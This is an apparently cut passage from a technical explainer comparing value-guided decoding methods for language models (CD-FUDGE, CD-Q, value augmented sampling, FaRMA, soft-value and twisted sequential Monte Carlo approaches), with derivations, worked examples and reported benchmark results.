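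Their modification computes both losses for each training example, one with the frozen copy and one without, and minimises the larger. They prove that the lowest achievable loss never rises when the copy is refreshed. This rules out runaway growth on a fixed dataset but doesn't show that the scores approach the true values. Their own results with the slow variant show that scores can be poor even when the loss is small. They also warn that the method is biased when the next state is random. CD-Q would avoid this bias because it averages over next tokens exactly. However, Mudgal and colleagues trained with the plain loss, so the guarantee about the lowest achievable loss doesn't apply to their scorers.

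Other researchers have mostly preferred final rewards. Zhou and colleagues call bootstrapping with deep networks notoriously unstable and favour regression on a fixed target. *Le Critique* (2026), which trains value functions for reinforcement learning on language models, uses pure Monte Carlo targets and accepts their higher variance to avoid bias. Errors in the value function do less harm there than in guided decoding, because they make the updates noisier without biasing them. In guided decoding, the scores directly set the token probabilities, so any error in the differences between scores changes the output. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning methods for language models, finds that most use Monte Carlo updates by default and leaves open whether more bootstrapping would work better.

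### Making responses longer

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model from 2023, as the base model and as the starting point for the scorers. Their results are outdated as a guide to what steering can achieve, but they are still a direct comparison of the two losses.

The researchers used each scorer in two ways. Tokenwise control applies the guided next-token rule. Blockwise control samples several 32-token continuations from the base model, keeps the one that gives the highest-scoring prefix, and repeats until the continuation it keeps ends the response. Blockwise control needs no extra training, and it would be the same as best-of-n if a block covered the entire response.

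The first test used the length reward, which is easy to check by counting tokens, and compared each method's reward with its KL divergence from the base model. Under tokenwise control, both scorers gave a better tradeoff than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that fine-tunes the model. Under blockwise control, CD-Q matched best-of-n, the strongest method in the test, while CD-FUDGE fell well behind. Blockwise CD-Q needed 6 samples per block to match best-of-50 on length.

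The divergence figures make this result plausible. The researchers estimate the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 2.93 for n = 50, and apply the same formula to each block. With six samples, the estimate is 0.96 per block, or 2.88 over three blocks. Choosing among six options three times can therefore move the output about as far from the base model as choosing once among fifty. The blockwise method also uses 6 sampled tokens for each token kept, against roughly 50 for best-of-50, and a user can start reading after the first block.

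To find out why CD-FUDGE did worse, Mudgal and colleagues had both scorers predict the length of finished responses from a test set of Reddit conversations. CD-Q's predictions followed the true lengths closely, and it was better at identifying the longer of two responses. CD-FUDGE's predictions were noisier, which the researchers suspect explains its weak blockwise results.

The test supports that suspicion only indirectly, because it used finished responses, whereas blockwise control mostly scores unfinished ones. At the last token the two losses have the same target, the real reward, so the difference must come from elsewhere in training, perhaps from the noisy targets that CD-FUDGE fits at earlier positions with the same network. The researchers didn't test that explanation, for example by giving CD-FUDGE more rollouts to average out the noise. Length is also an unusual reward because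 it depends only on when the response ends, and the base model's probability of ending at each point directly enters CD-Q's targets. An advantage on length may not carry over to a reward that depends on the meaning of the text.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and summaries

For the second reward, Mudgal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's dataset of paired responses, in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful one. They then used a larger model, PaLM 2-L, to choose between guided and unguided responses. Tokenwise control did only slightly better than the base model with either scorer.

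In the 2023 preprint, which used a safety reward, blockwise control with either scorer gave substantial gains but did not match best-of-n. The researchers also tested the scorers on comparing pairs of finished responses, where guessing scores 0.50.

| Scorer | Accuracy on safety pairs (2023) | Accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness pairs (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| CD-FUDGE | 0.63 | 0.63 |
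| CD-Q | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The 2023 test used 500 pairs, too few to draw a strong conclusion from the gap between the two scorers. They tied on the later test, so CD-Q's advantage on length didn't reappear.

Both scorers were well short of the reward model's accuracy of 0.71. The gap is entirely fitting error, because the value of a finished response is its reward, so a perfect scorer would agree with the reward model on every pair. If a scorer were equally likely to disagree with the reward model whether the reward model was right or wrong, an accuracy of 0.63 would mean that the two agreed on only about 81% of pairs. Unfinished prefixes are harder to score. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to noisy training data and call good accuracy on this test necessary but not sufficient for a reliable scorer.

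Part of the trouble was overoptimisation, in which guidance exploits errors in the reward model instead of improving the text. The preprint measured average safety under tokenwise control, with the unguided base model set to 1.0. Measured with the same reward model used to train the scorers, safety under moderate guidance was between 0.97 and 1.07, with no steady rise as β increased. Measured with a separate, larger reward model, it was below 1.0 at most settings. At a guidance strength of 2.0, CD-FUDGE scored 0.84 and CD-Q 0.73.

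Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report similar limits with a newer model in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. On the same kind of preference data, plain controlled decoding gave no meaningful reward gain with Llama3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. They argue that guidance can be weak even when the scorer is accurate. For example, if the base model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1, and its reward is 1 higher than the alternative's, the guided rule with β = 1 raises that probability only to 0.23. A larger β would raise it further but make overoptimisation more likely.

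Controlled decoding did well on a task where one token decided the outcome. Zhou and colleagues gave a language model a set of paths leading out from a central point and asked for the path to a given goal. The base model picked the first step at random and then followed that path correctly, so with d paths its accuracy was 1/d. Controlled decoding came close to perfect accuracy, while fine-tuning with REINFORCE or RPO did no better than the base model. The right first step has a value of 1 and every other first step has a value of 0, a far larger difference than a scorer usually has to detect between two candidate words in a conversation.

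Mudgal and colleagues also tested controlled decoding on summarization. They trained a reward model on TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries of online posts, and again used PaLM 2-L to judge the results. This test is part of the support for their claim that controlled decoding is effective on popular benchmarks. As with helpfulness, the results depend on another model's judgment, so they are less direct evidence than a token count.

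### Combining rewards

A developer who wants safe responses that are also long can train one scorer for each reward and add their outputs during generation. This is exact for prefix values because V is an average, so the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their values. The sum isn't exact for soft values, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials doesn't split into separate terms.

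Mudgal and colleagues tried this in the preprint with blockwise CD-Q. With only the safety scorer, responses stayed about as long as the base model's, whereas best-of-n made them about three times longer even though length was not rewarded. Adding the length scorer made responses longer and lowered the win rate on safety. The scorers did not need retraining to be combined, and they report that the benefits also carried over to a base model the scorer had not seen in training.

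## Value augmented sampling: blending both kinds of training target

A scorer's training target can mix the final reward, which CD-FUDGE uses for every prefix, with the scorer's own estimates one token later, which CD-Q uses. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld et al., 2024) introduces value augmented sampling (VAS), which uses such a mix. VAS trains the scorer with TD(λ), where λ sets how much of the target comes from the real reward. The paper uses λ between 0.95 and 0.98.

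### Sampling once from a frozen model

During training, the base model writes a batch of responses, a reward model scores each finished response, and a separate network learns to predict values for all the prefixes in the batch.

One batch is enough because the base model never changes, so the value of each prefix stays the same throughout training and old samples remain valid. PPO also trains a value function, but it updates the language model at the same time, which changes the values the function is trained to estimate. Han and colleagues blame this joint training for the weak results of reinforcement learning. They also claim that VAS finds the optimal reward-maximising policy, but whether this is true depends on whether V or the soft value is the right score.

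### The TD(λ) target

Let S(t) be the scorer's current output for the prefix that ends at token t, with t = 0 for the prompt alone. The response has T tokens and earns reward r, and m = T − t is the number of tokens still to come. The target for an unfinished prefix is

(1 − λ) × [S(t+1) + λ × S(t+2) + … + λ^(m−2) × S(T−1)] + λ^(m−1) × r

The weights add up to 1, so the target is an average of the later scores and the real reward. The target for the finished response is r. There is a shorter way to compute the same numbers, starting from the end:

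target(t) = (1 − λ) × S(t+1) + λ × target(t+1)

Suppose a response has three tokens and earns a reward of 1. The scorer currently gives 0.30 to the prompt, 0.40 to the prefix after one token and 0.60 after two. With λ = 0.95:

- After two tokens, the next token ends the response, so the target is 1.
- After one token, it is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.98.
- For the prompt, it is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.951.

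| Prefix | Current score | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.951 | 1 |
| After one token | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 |
| After two tokens | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a response this short, training with λ = 0.95 is almost the same as Monte Carlo training, but the difference grows with length because the weight on the real reward shrinks with each remaining token. The next table shows that weight at three distances from the end.

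| λ | 10 tokens to come | 50 tokens to come | 200 tokens to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.00004 |
| 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the start of a 200-token response, the scorer learns almost entirely from its own later estimates, even with λ = 0.98. It looks ahead 1/(1 − λ) tokens on average, which is 20 for λ = 0.95 and 50 for λ = 0.98.

### What the blend gains and costs

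The target can be rewritten as the prefix's current score plus a series of changes. In the example, the score rises by 0.10, then by 0.20, and then by 0.40 when the real reward arrives. The prompt's target is

0.30 + 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.95² × 0.40 = 0.951

Each later change counts for less. When the scores are correct and the base model wrote the text, every change averages 0, by the one-step identity, and changes at different tokens are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If 200 tokens remain and each one typically moves the value by s, a Monte Carlo target has a standard deviation of 14.1s, compared with 5.0s for λ = 0.98, 3.2s for λ = 0.95 and s for λ = 0.

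The drawback of blending is that errors in the scores carry over into the targets. If the scorer overrates every unfinished prefix by 0.2, a Monte Carlo target is still right on average, but a blended target with λ = 0.95 is 0.07 too high when 10 tokens remain and 0.18 too high when 50 remain.

These errors fade faster than they would in CD-Q, where the real reward moves back one token per round of training. With λ = 0.95 and the same idealised rounds, about half of an initial error at the start of a 200-token response would remain after 10 rounds and almost none after 20, whereas CD-Q would need about 200 rounds to remove it.

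VAS also differs from CD-Q in how the base model's behaviour enters the training. CD-Q's target averages over possible next tokens using the base model's probabilities, so CD-Q can learn from text the base model didn't write. The TD(λ) target in VAS uses the token that actually came next instead of this average, so the scorer learns the values of whichever model wrote the text. The responses therefore have to come from the base model, but the trainer needs only text and rewards, not probabilities.

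### Choosing the next token

During generation, VAS applies the guided next-token rule to the base model's k most likely tokens. The scorer evaluates each of these, and every other token in the vocabulary receives the average of the k scores.

Suppose k is 3 and β is 2. The remaining tokens share a probability of 0.10 between them and receive the average score, 0.40.

| Token | Base probability | Score | Guided probability |
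|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

VAS can still choose unscored tokens, at roughly the rate the base model would, whereas FUDGE sets their probability to 0. Giving unscored tokens the average score is also safer than giving them a fixed one. If they received a score of 0 and the rewards were all negative, like the length reward in controlled decoding, every unscored token would score higher than every scored one. The average moves with the other scores, so adding a constant to all of them still doesn't change the token probabilities.

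Most of the work of scoring k candidates at each position can be shared, as *Reward-Augmented Decoding* explains. In a scorer that reads from left to right, adding a token leaves the earlier internal representations unchanged, so the scorer has to process only the new token for each candidate. With 20 candidates and 200 positions, that is 4,000 tokens, compared with about 400,000 if the scorer reread the whole response for every candidate.

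The scorer can also be smaller than the model it guides. Han and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter scorer to guide a 7-billion-parameter model. If compute is proportional to parameters, scoring 20 candidates takes about 2.9 times as much compute as the base model's pass, for a total equivalent to about 3.9 base-model passes per token. Best-of-128 takes 128 passes per token, plus 128 calls to the reward model at the end.

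### Results from 2024

The main experiments used Llama models with 7 billion parameters, which are now several generations old. Han and colleagues tested VAS on summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. Its rivals included PPO, DPO (a method that fine-tunes the model directly on preference pairs), two versions of FUDGE, and best-of-128. The figure that reports head-to-head results gives these rates:

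| Opponent | Share of comparisons won by VAS |
|---|---|
| The fine-tuned starting model, unguided | 80.29% |
| PPO | 66.86% |
| DPO | 65.25% ± 4.10 |
| Online FUDGE | 64.95% |
| Best-of-128 | 54.25% |

The main text gives VAS's win rate against DPO as 55%, but the figure gives 65%. The gap is too large to be rounding, and the simplest explanation is a one-digit typo. The figure's value is more likely to be the measured one because it has a margin of error and is close to the rates for PPO and Online FUDGE. A 65% win rate means VAS clearly beat DPO, whereas 55% would be near parity, like the result against best-of-128. Han (2025), in *Future of Personalized, Aligned Language Models*, an MIT thesis on the same method, repeats the claim that VAS outperforms DPO, which is consistent with either number.

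The win over Online FUDGE is the most direct evidence about the choice of target, since FUDGE's inherited labels are the λ = 1 case. But a single comparison between trained scorers isn't enough to separate the effect of λ from ordinary variation between training runs.

Han and colleagues also tested VAS on GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, by teaching it to use a new software tool. With one example, the success rate rose from 62.8% to 84.5%. VAS can be used with a closed model because it doesn't need access to the model's weights. Training needs only sampled text, and decoding needs the probabilities of the most likely next tokens and some way to change them.

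### More data, and less of the real reward

In one ablation, increasing the number of sampled responses from 32,000 to 64,000 and then to 96,000 lowered the scorer's validation error from 0.852 to 0.676 (21%) and raised the average reward of the guided text from 0.287 to 0.411 (43%). The scorer was still short of data at the two smaller sizes, and these results don't show that 96,000 responses were enough.

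The reward can improve faster than the error because some of the error may be impossible to remove. If the error compares predictions with the rewards of sampled responses, even a perfect scorer has an error equal to the variance of those rewards. The removable error would then have fallen by more than 21%.

Han and colleagues also ran an ablation with λ = 0, or TD(0), which trains each prefix only on the score one token later. They kept λ at 0.95 or above for the main experiments, perhaps because score errors leak into the targets, as shown above.

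### One output for every vocabulary token

The scorer in the main experiments outputs one number per text, so it needs k passes to compare k candidates. A network could instead read the prefix once and output a score for every token in the vocabulary, as the language model does with probabilities. Mudgal and colleagues describe CD-Q's scorer this way. An appendix to the VAS paper tests this design and reports two problems and a partial remedy.

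Rare tokens receive arbitrary scores. As in DIRECTOR, only the token that came next gets a label at each position. A token that the base model picks once in 10,000 draws gets almost no labels, so its score depends mostly on the network's other training. The guided rule exponentiates the scores, so an error can make a rare token likely. With β = 2, a token with a base probability of 0.0001 needs a score only 4.6 above the others to match the weight of a token with a base probability near 1.

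Exact averaging also did worse than using the sampled next token. One pass produces all the scores, so the trainer can compute CD-Q's full average, which in theory removes sampling noise without further passes. But the average includes untrained outputs. If rarely sampled tokens have a combined probability of 5% and their scores are too high by 2, every target is 0.1 too high, and bootstrapping adds a similar error at each earlier token. A target based on the sampled token uses only an output that the same dataset also trains, which likely explains its better result.

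Dueling heads narrowed the gap. This design, borrowed from Q-learning for games, splits the score into two parts:

score of z = value of the prefix + advantage of z − average advantage over all tokens

Every training position improves the estimate of the prefix's value, whichever token came next. A token with few labels and an advantage near the average therefore gets roughly the prefix's own value, much as VAS gives the average score to tokens outside the top k. That score is harmless but carries no information about the token. The dueling version still performed worse than the scorer that reads each candidate separately.

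These results are evidence against CD-Q's target, but they don't refute it. CD-Q did well on response length, where the base model's probability of stopping enters the average directly. Mudgal et al. and Han et al. used different base models, rewards and training text, and neither group tested the other's scorer in its own setup.

### Later scorers that need a single call

Researchers kept pursuing single-pass scoring despite these problems. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists two scorers that rate all candidates in one query. One of them, ARM, comes from 2024 work on low-rank parametrization and approximates the slower scorer of *Reward-Augmented Decoding*. The scores form a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each token. In a low-rank version of this table, each entry is the dot product of two short lists of numbers, one for the prefix and one for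 the token. One pass produces the prefix's list, and the token lists stay fixed after training.

The other is FaRMA, from the 2025 work of Rashid and colleagues. It has the same architecture as a language model and starts from the base model's weights. Training alternates between two losses. The first is the usual preference loss on pairs of finished responses. The second applies to prefixes cut from the preferred responses:

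½ × (score of the prefix − highest score among its possible next tokens)²

This bootstrapped target uses a maximum where CD-Q uses an average. If the scores match it exactly at every position, each prefix's score equals the reward of its best possible completion. Computing the maximum requires a score for every token in the vocabulary, so a scorer that processes one candidate at a time would need tens of thousands of passes per target.

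Rashid and colleagues justify the maximum with an example. One opening leads to rewards of 6 and −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The prefix values are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding scores the second opening higher even though only the first can reach 6. They object that a score meant to improve the base model shouldn't depend on how the base model would continue. The second opening does have the higher expected reward if the base model writes the rest unguided, but if guidance continues to the end, the first has the higher soft value once β exceeds about 0.34.

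FaRMA provably never ranks an opening of the best response below another opening, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. With finite data, the maximum is the operation most exposed to the rare-token problem, because it tends to pick overrated outputs. If 100,000 outputs had the same true score and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest would be about 4.4 standard deviations too high on average. The second loss contains no real reward to correct this error, so the correction has to come from the preference loss, which trains only the outputs at the ends of finished responses.

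On summaries of Reddit posts, with Llama-3.2-1B as the base model, FaRMA made an average of 53 calls to the base model and 53 to the scorer per response, compared with 60 to the base model and 603 to the scorer for controlled decoding with ten candidates.

| Method | Summaries: reward | Summaries: minutes for all prompts | Dialogue: reward | Dialogue: minutes for all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
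| Base model | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| FaRMA, half-size scorer | – | – | 1.41 | 3 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |

The rewards are averages over 100 prompts for summaries and 50 for dialogue, with standard errors between 0.12 and 0.22. FaRMA's lead over controlled decoding on summaries is much larger than these errors, but its differences from DPO and PPO are within them. Halving the scorer's size lost much of the gain on dialogue, a less favourable result than the 1-billion-parameter scorer might suggest.

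The comparison doesn't show that the maximum is a better target than the average. Controlled decoding improved on the base model by less than one standard error on either task, so its scorer may have been poorly trained. The two methods also used different training data, with FaRMA learning from human preference pairs and controlled decoding from the base model's rollouts. The rewards also don't guarantee good text. One of the paper's samples summarizes a post by a woman who always has to initiate plans with her boyfriend. FaRMA's summary says that she always initiates plans but that he is "more likely to reach out and suggest plans". The DPO and controlled-decoding samples contain similar contradictions, but the PPO sample does not.

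In *SyRuP* (2026), a method for making models follow their system prompts (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), the reward head computes one vector from the current state of the text and uses it to score only the tokens that the base model already finds plausible. The decoder adds this learned score to the base model's own, along with a measure of how far the system prompt shifts each token's score relative to a neutral prompt, and weights the two additions separately. This restriction protects the decoder from arbitrary scores on rare tokens, but it doesn't help a bootstrapped target that averages or maximises over the whole vocabulary during training.

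## Soft values: predicting reward when the rest of the text is guided too

Controlled decoding and VAS both score a prefix by V, which assumes that the base model writes the rest unguided. In practice, the decoder guides the rest too, and this helps some prefixes more than others. In the two-token example with β = 2, guiding the second token raises the chance of a reward from 0.25 to 0.71 after A, but only from 0.75 to 0.96 after B, so V overstates B's advantage. The soft value accounts for this later guidance.

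### Deriving the soft value

Let y be a finished response, r(y) its reward and q any distribution over finished responses. The objective is

J(q) = β × (average reward under q) − KL(q, π0)

The algebra that gave the best distribution for a single token also works for finished responses. J is highest when q is

π*(y) = π0(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(β × r) over the base model's responses to the prompt. The highest value of J is log Z.

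To sample from π* one token at a time, the decoder needs the probability that π* gives to each prefix. This is the sum of π*(y) over all finished responses that begin with the prefix:

π*(prefix) = π0(prefix) × [average of exp(β × r) over the base model's completions] / Z

The soft value is (1/β) times the logarithm of the bracket, so the bracket equals exp(β × soft(prefix)). Dividing π*(prefix + z) by π*(prefix) gives

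π*(z | prefix) = π0(z | prefix) × exp(β × [soft(prefix + z) − soft(prefix)])

This is the guided next-token rule with the soft value as the score. The term soft(prefix) is the same for every z and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, which means that

soft(prefix) = (1/β) × log(sum over z of π0(z | prefix) × exp(β × soft(prefix + z)))

For a finished response, the soft value is the reward. This recursion replaces the one-step identity for V and uses the logarithm of averaged exponentials instead of a plain average.

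Zhou and colleagues also interpret the soft value as the highest average reward achievable from a prefix after subtracting 1/β times the KL divergence needed to get it. In the example, guided text after A has an average reward of 0.711 and a KL divergence of 0.468, so A's soft value is 0.711 − 0.468/2 = 0.477.

The soft value describes guided text, but its formula averages only over unguided completions, so it can be learned from ordinary rollouts of the base model. This works because adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix. It would not work in a conversation where the text included a person's unpredictable replies.

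When β is close to 0, the soft value is approximately V + (β/2) × the variance of the reward. V is then a good substitute for the soft value if the variance is about the same for every candidate. As β grows, the soft value approaches the highest reward of any possible completion.

### Three rules on the two-token example

With β = 2, the soft value of A is (1/2) × log(0.75 + 0.25 × exp(2)) = 0.477, and the soft value of B is 0.878. The weights are 0.8 × exp(2 × 0.477) = 2.08 for A and 0.2 × exp(2 × 0.878) = 1.16 for B, so B's probability is 0.358, compared with 0.405 with prefix values.

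The table compares these scores with FUDGE's log V, which has no β of its own. Here each rule guides both tokens.

| β | Score | Probability of B | Average reward | KL divergence | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | V | 0.405 | 0.811 | 0.451 | 1.170 |
| 2 | Soft value | 0.358 | 0.799 | 0.424 | 1.174 |
| 2 | log V (FUDGE) | 0.429 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 0.950 |
| 8 | V | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.627 | 6.372 |
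| 8 | Soft value | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.044 | 6.951 |
| 8 | log V (FUDGE) | 0.429 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 6.950 |

At β = 2, guiding with V gives a J only 0.004 lower than guiding with the soft value. At β = 8, it reaches almost the same reward as the soft value but moves much further from the base model. Strong guidance on the second token nearly always earns the reward, even after A, so there is little to gain from forcing B. As β grows, the soft rule's probability of B levels off at 0.429, which is B's share of the base model's rewarded responses, while the probability under V keeps rising towards 1.

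These results contradict Proposition 3.1 of *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, which states that the guided rule with V maximises the average reward of the whole response under a limit on KL divergence. In the example, V with β = 2 gets an average reward of 0.811 at a divergence of 0.451, while the soft rule, with a slightly larger β, gets 0.813 at the same divergence. The proposition holds for the last token of a response, where the score is the reward itself, and is nearly right when guidance is weak.

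Zhou and colleagues construct a case where the loss is large. One opening always gives a reward of 0.1. The other gives 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, so its V is 0.05. As β grows, the rule with V converges to choosing the safe opening and earning 0.1. The soft rule favors the risky opening once β exceeds about 1.4, and with large β it steers the rest of the text to the reward of 1.

They also claim that V leads to a higher KL divergence than the soft rule in this case if the base model rarely chooses the safe opening. But their calculation for the soft rule counts only the choice of opening. Later guidance also raises the chance of the reward from 5% to near certainty, which adds log 20 = 3.0. With that included, the claim holds only if the base model chooses the safe opening less than a twentieth as often as the risky one.

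### FUDGE as a special case

Suppose the reward is 0 if the text has the desired attribute and −∞ if it does not. With β = 1, exp(r) is then 1 or 0, and its average over the base model's completions is the probability that the text will have the attribute. The soft value is the logarithm of this probability, so the guided rule becomes FUDGE's rule.

FUDGE therefore solves the whole-response problem exactly for a reward that forbids failures. Zhou and colleagues write that it does not solve this problem, which is true for a reward of 0 or 1 with a finite β.

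The same idea extends FUDGE's training method to other rewards. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) treat the exponentiated reward as the probability of an imagined event, which a classifier can then learn to predict from each prefix. To keep the exponentiated reward between 0 and 1, the trainer would need to divide it by its largest possible value, which is often unknown.

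### Regression on the exponentiated reward

The simplest way to learn soft values is to change the target in CD-FUDGE. Let ψ be a network that estimates exp(β × soft value). For a response of T tokens sampled from the base model, the loss is

sum over t from 1 to T of (ψ(prompt + first t tokens) − exp(β × r))²

The average target for a prefix equals the bracketed term in the derivation above, so the best prediction is correct. The decoder then multiplies each token's base probability by ψ. The exponential has to come before the averaging, because a network trained with squared error to predict β × r would learn β × V, and the guided rule would again use prefix values.

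The target is fixed but noisy. Suppose the rewards that follow a prefix are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how many rollouts from that prefix it takes to estimate ψ with a standard error of 10%.

| β | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 172 |
| 2 | 5,360 |
| 3 | 810,000 |

The number rises so quickly because a few rollouts with unusually high rewards dominate the average. A network can combine evidence from similar prefixes, but its training data must still include those rollouts.

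Zhou and colleagues show that when the reward is 0 or 1 and a prefix succeeds with probability p, the noise, measured as the standard deviation of exp(β × r) divided by its mean, never exceeds the square root of (1 − p)/p, however large β is. That limit is 1.7 for A in the example, but 32 for a prefix that succeeds once in 1,000 tries.

### Consistency losses

A scorer can also learn soft values by bootstrapping. Zhao and colleagues describe a loss that penalises violations of the recursion, and they relate it to soft Q-learning. If S is the scorer's current estimate of the soft value, the loss for an unfinished prefix is

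(β × S(prefix) − log(sum over z of π0(z | prefix) × exp(β × S(prefix + z))))²

At the last token, the target is β × r. Training then works as in CD-Q. The training text can come from any source, but the reward signal moves back one token per round, and the sum over possible next tokens includes tokens that never appear in the text.

The exponential makes overestimates on those unseen tokens more harmful. Suppose every next token has a true soft value of 0, but the scorer gives a value of 4 to one token that the base model chooses with probability 0.001. With β = 2, the target for the prefix rises from 0 to 0.69, whereas CD-Q's plain average would rise to only 0.004.

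### Contrastive losses and twisted sampling

Zhao and colleagues developed a different kind of loss for sequential Monte Carlo, a method that generates many responses in parallel. After each token, the method copies partial responses that look promising and drops others. They call the scores used for this selection twist functions, and the ideal one is exp(β × soft value), up to a constant.

Their contrastive loss compares two distributions over prefixes of each length t:

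- the target distribution, which is the probability that π* gives to each prefix
- the scorer's distribution, which is proportional to π0(prefix) × ψ(prefix)

The loss is the KL divergence from the target to the scorer's distribution, summed over all lengths. Gradient descent raises log ψ on prefixes sampled from the target and lowers it on prefixes sampled from the scorer's distribution, until the two distributions match. In the two-token example with β = 2, a scorer that starts with the same ψ for A and B gives B probability 0.200, while the target gives it 0.358. The update raises log ψ(B) in proportion to the difference, 0.158, and lowers log ψ(A) by the same amount.

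This direction of the KL divergence heavily penalises a scorer that gives almost no probability to prefixes the target contains. Zhao and colleagues chose it hoping that early errors would not make the sampler drop prefixes that could still lead to good responses.

Sampling from the target is difficult. If the reward is the probability of an event, the trainer can sample from the base model and keep each response with probability equal to its reward, but this is slow when the event is rare. Otherwise, the trainer samples full responses from the base model or the current guided model and weights each one by exp(β × r) × π0(y), divided by the probability that the sampled model gives it. If none of the sampled responses has a high reward, the scorer learns from text that misrepresents the target.

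SIXO, an earlier method that Zhao and colleagues adapted, trains a classifier to tell prefixes of target samples from prefixes of base-model samples, so it also needs samples from the target. The classifier's log-odds equal β × soft value plus a constant.

### How the losses compare

Zhao and colleagues tested the losses on three small tasks. A 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories had to write toxic stories, GPT2-Medium had to write one-star reviews, and the story model had to write 15 tokens that led into 10 given tokens. The table shows the KL divergence between each method's output and the ideal distribution, averaged over the method's output (lower is better). PPO and distributional policy gradient (DPG) fine-tune a model instead of training a scorer.

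| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 | 0.55 | 23.93 |
| Consistency | 1.52 | 0.94 | 31.35 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 0.73 | 20.34 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 1.01 | 60.93 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 0.72 | 13.27 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.04 | 19.37 |

The contrastive loss gave the best scorer on the first two tasks, and SIXO gave the best on the third, where exact target samples were available. PPO came closest on toxic stories by this measure. When Zhao and colleagues averaged over the target's text instead, which shows what kinds of text a method misses, PPO scored 1.32 and the contrastive scorer 1.07.

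FUDGE probably did poorly because successes were rare, especially when the model had to lead into 10 specific tokens. The first two tasks each used a single prompt, so they measure how well a loss can fit one target but not how well a scorer handles new prompts.

In another test, the target was stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by sampling from the base model could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. With the contrastive scorer, the guided next-token rule came close to the target with far fewer samples, and copying and dropping partial responses neither helped nor hurt. The recursion explains why copying and dropping made no difference. When the decoder samples with the guided rule, the weight of each partial response is the sum over z of π0(z | prefix) × ψ(prefix + z), divided by ψ(prefix). If the scores satisfy the recursion, every partial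 response has the same weight, so the weights give no reason to copy one and drop another.

### Estimating the average by rollouts

In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoid training a scorer. They estimate the ideal twist during generation by sampling continuations of the partial response. The estimate covers a fixed number of blocks of tokens, so it misses any reward that arrives later. With Qwen2.5-7B, their method reached 87.8% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and 78.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. They report that it consistently beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method.

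These scores don't show how much the lookahead contributes, because the method's main stage selects partial responses by the rewards they have earned so far. The method uses rollouts only in a later step, which tries to replace duplicated partial responses that have low rewards.

### Learning the whole distribution of rewards

The soft value of a prefix depends only on β and the distribution of the base model's rewards after that prefix. Zhou and colleagues' Q♯ therefore trains a network to predict this distribution. The same network gives the soft value for any β, whereas a network trained on exp(β × r) gives it only for the β used in training.

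For a reward of 0 or 1, the distribution has a single unknown, the success probability p, and the soft value is

(1/β) × log(1 + p × (exp(β) − 1))

With p = 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, the formula gives 0.477 and 0.878 at β = 2, and 0.827 and 0.964 at β = 8. Since p is V, a scorer trained for controlled decoding on a 0/1 reward also works for the soft rule, with only the formula at generation time changed.

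The formula also shows why guidance with V can boost promising candidates too much. Zhou and colleagues set β to 10 by default, which gives each candidate a weight of π0 × (1 + 22,025 × p). Unless p is tiny, this is nearly proportional to FUDGE's π0 × p, so a candidate with p = 0.75 gets about 3 times the boost of one with p = 0.25. With V as the score, it would get exp(10 × 0.5), or about 148, times the boost.

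For binary rewards, Q♯ uses cross-entropy loss, as FUDGE does. For other rewards, the network can divide the reward range into bins and predict a probability for each. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the bin that contains the actual reward, and the soft value is

(1/β) × log(sum over bins of probability × exp(β × the bin's reward))

This method avoids bootstrapping, but large values of β magnify errors in the predicted probabilities of the top bins. Suppose a prefix always leads to a reward of 0 and the network gives a probability of 0.001 to a reward of 1. V would be wrong by only 0.001, but the soft value at β = 10 would be 0.31 instead of 0.

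### How Q♯ collects training text

Q♯ also changes which prefixes the scorer is trained on, because a scorer trained only on base-model text may be inaccurate on the prefixes that guidance produces. In each training round, the current guided model writes the first part of a response, and the base model takes over at a random position and finishes it. Q♯ uses the final reward to label only the prefixes after the switch. The base model wrote the continuations of these prefixes, so the labels follow the right distribution, and the guided openings make the prefixes resemble those the scorer will score during decoding.

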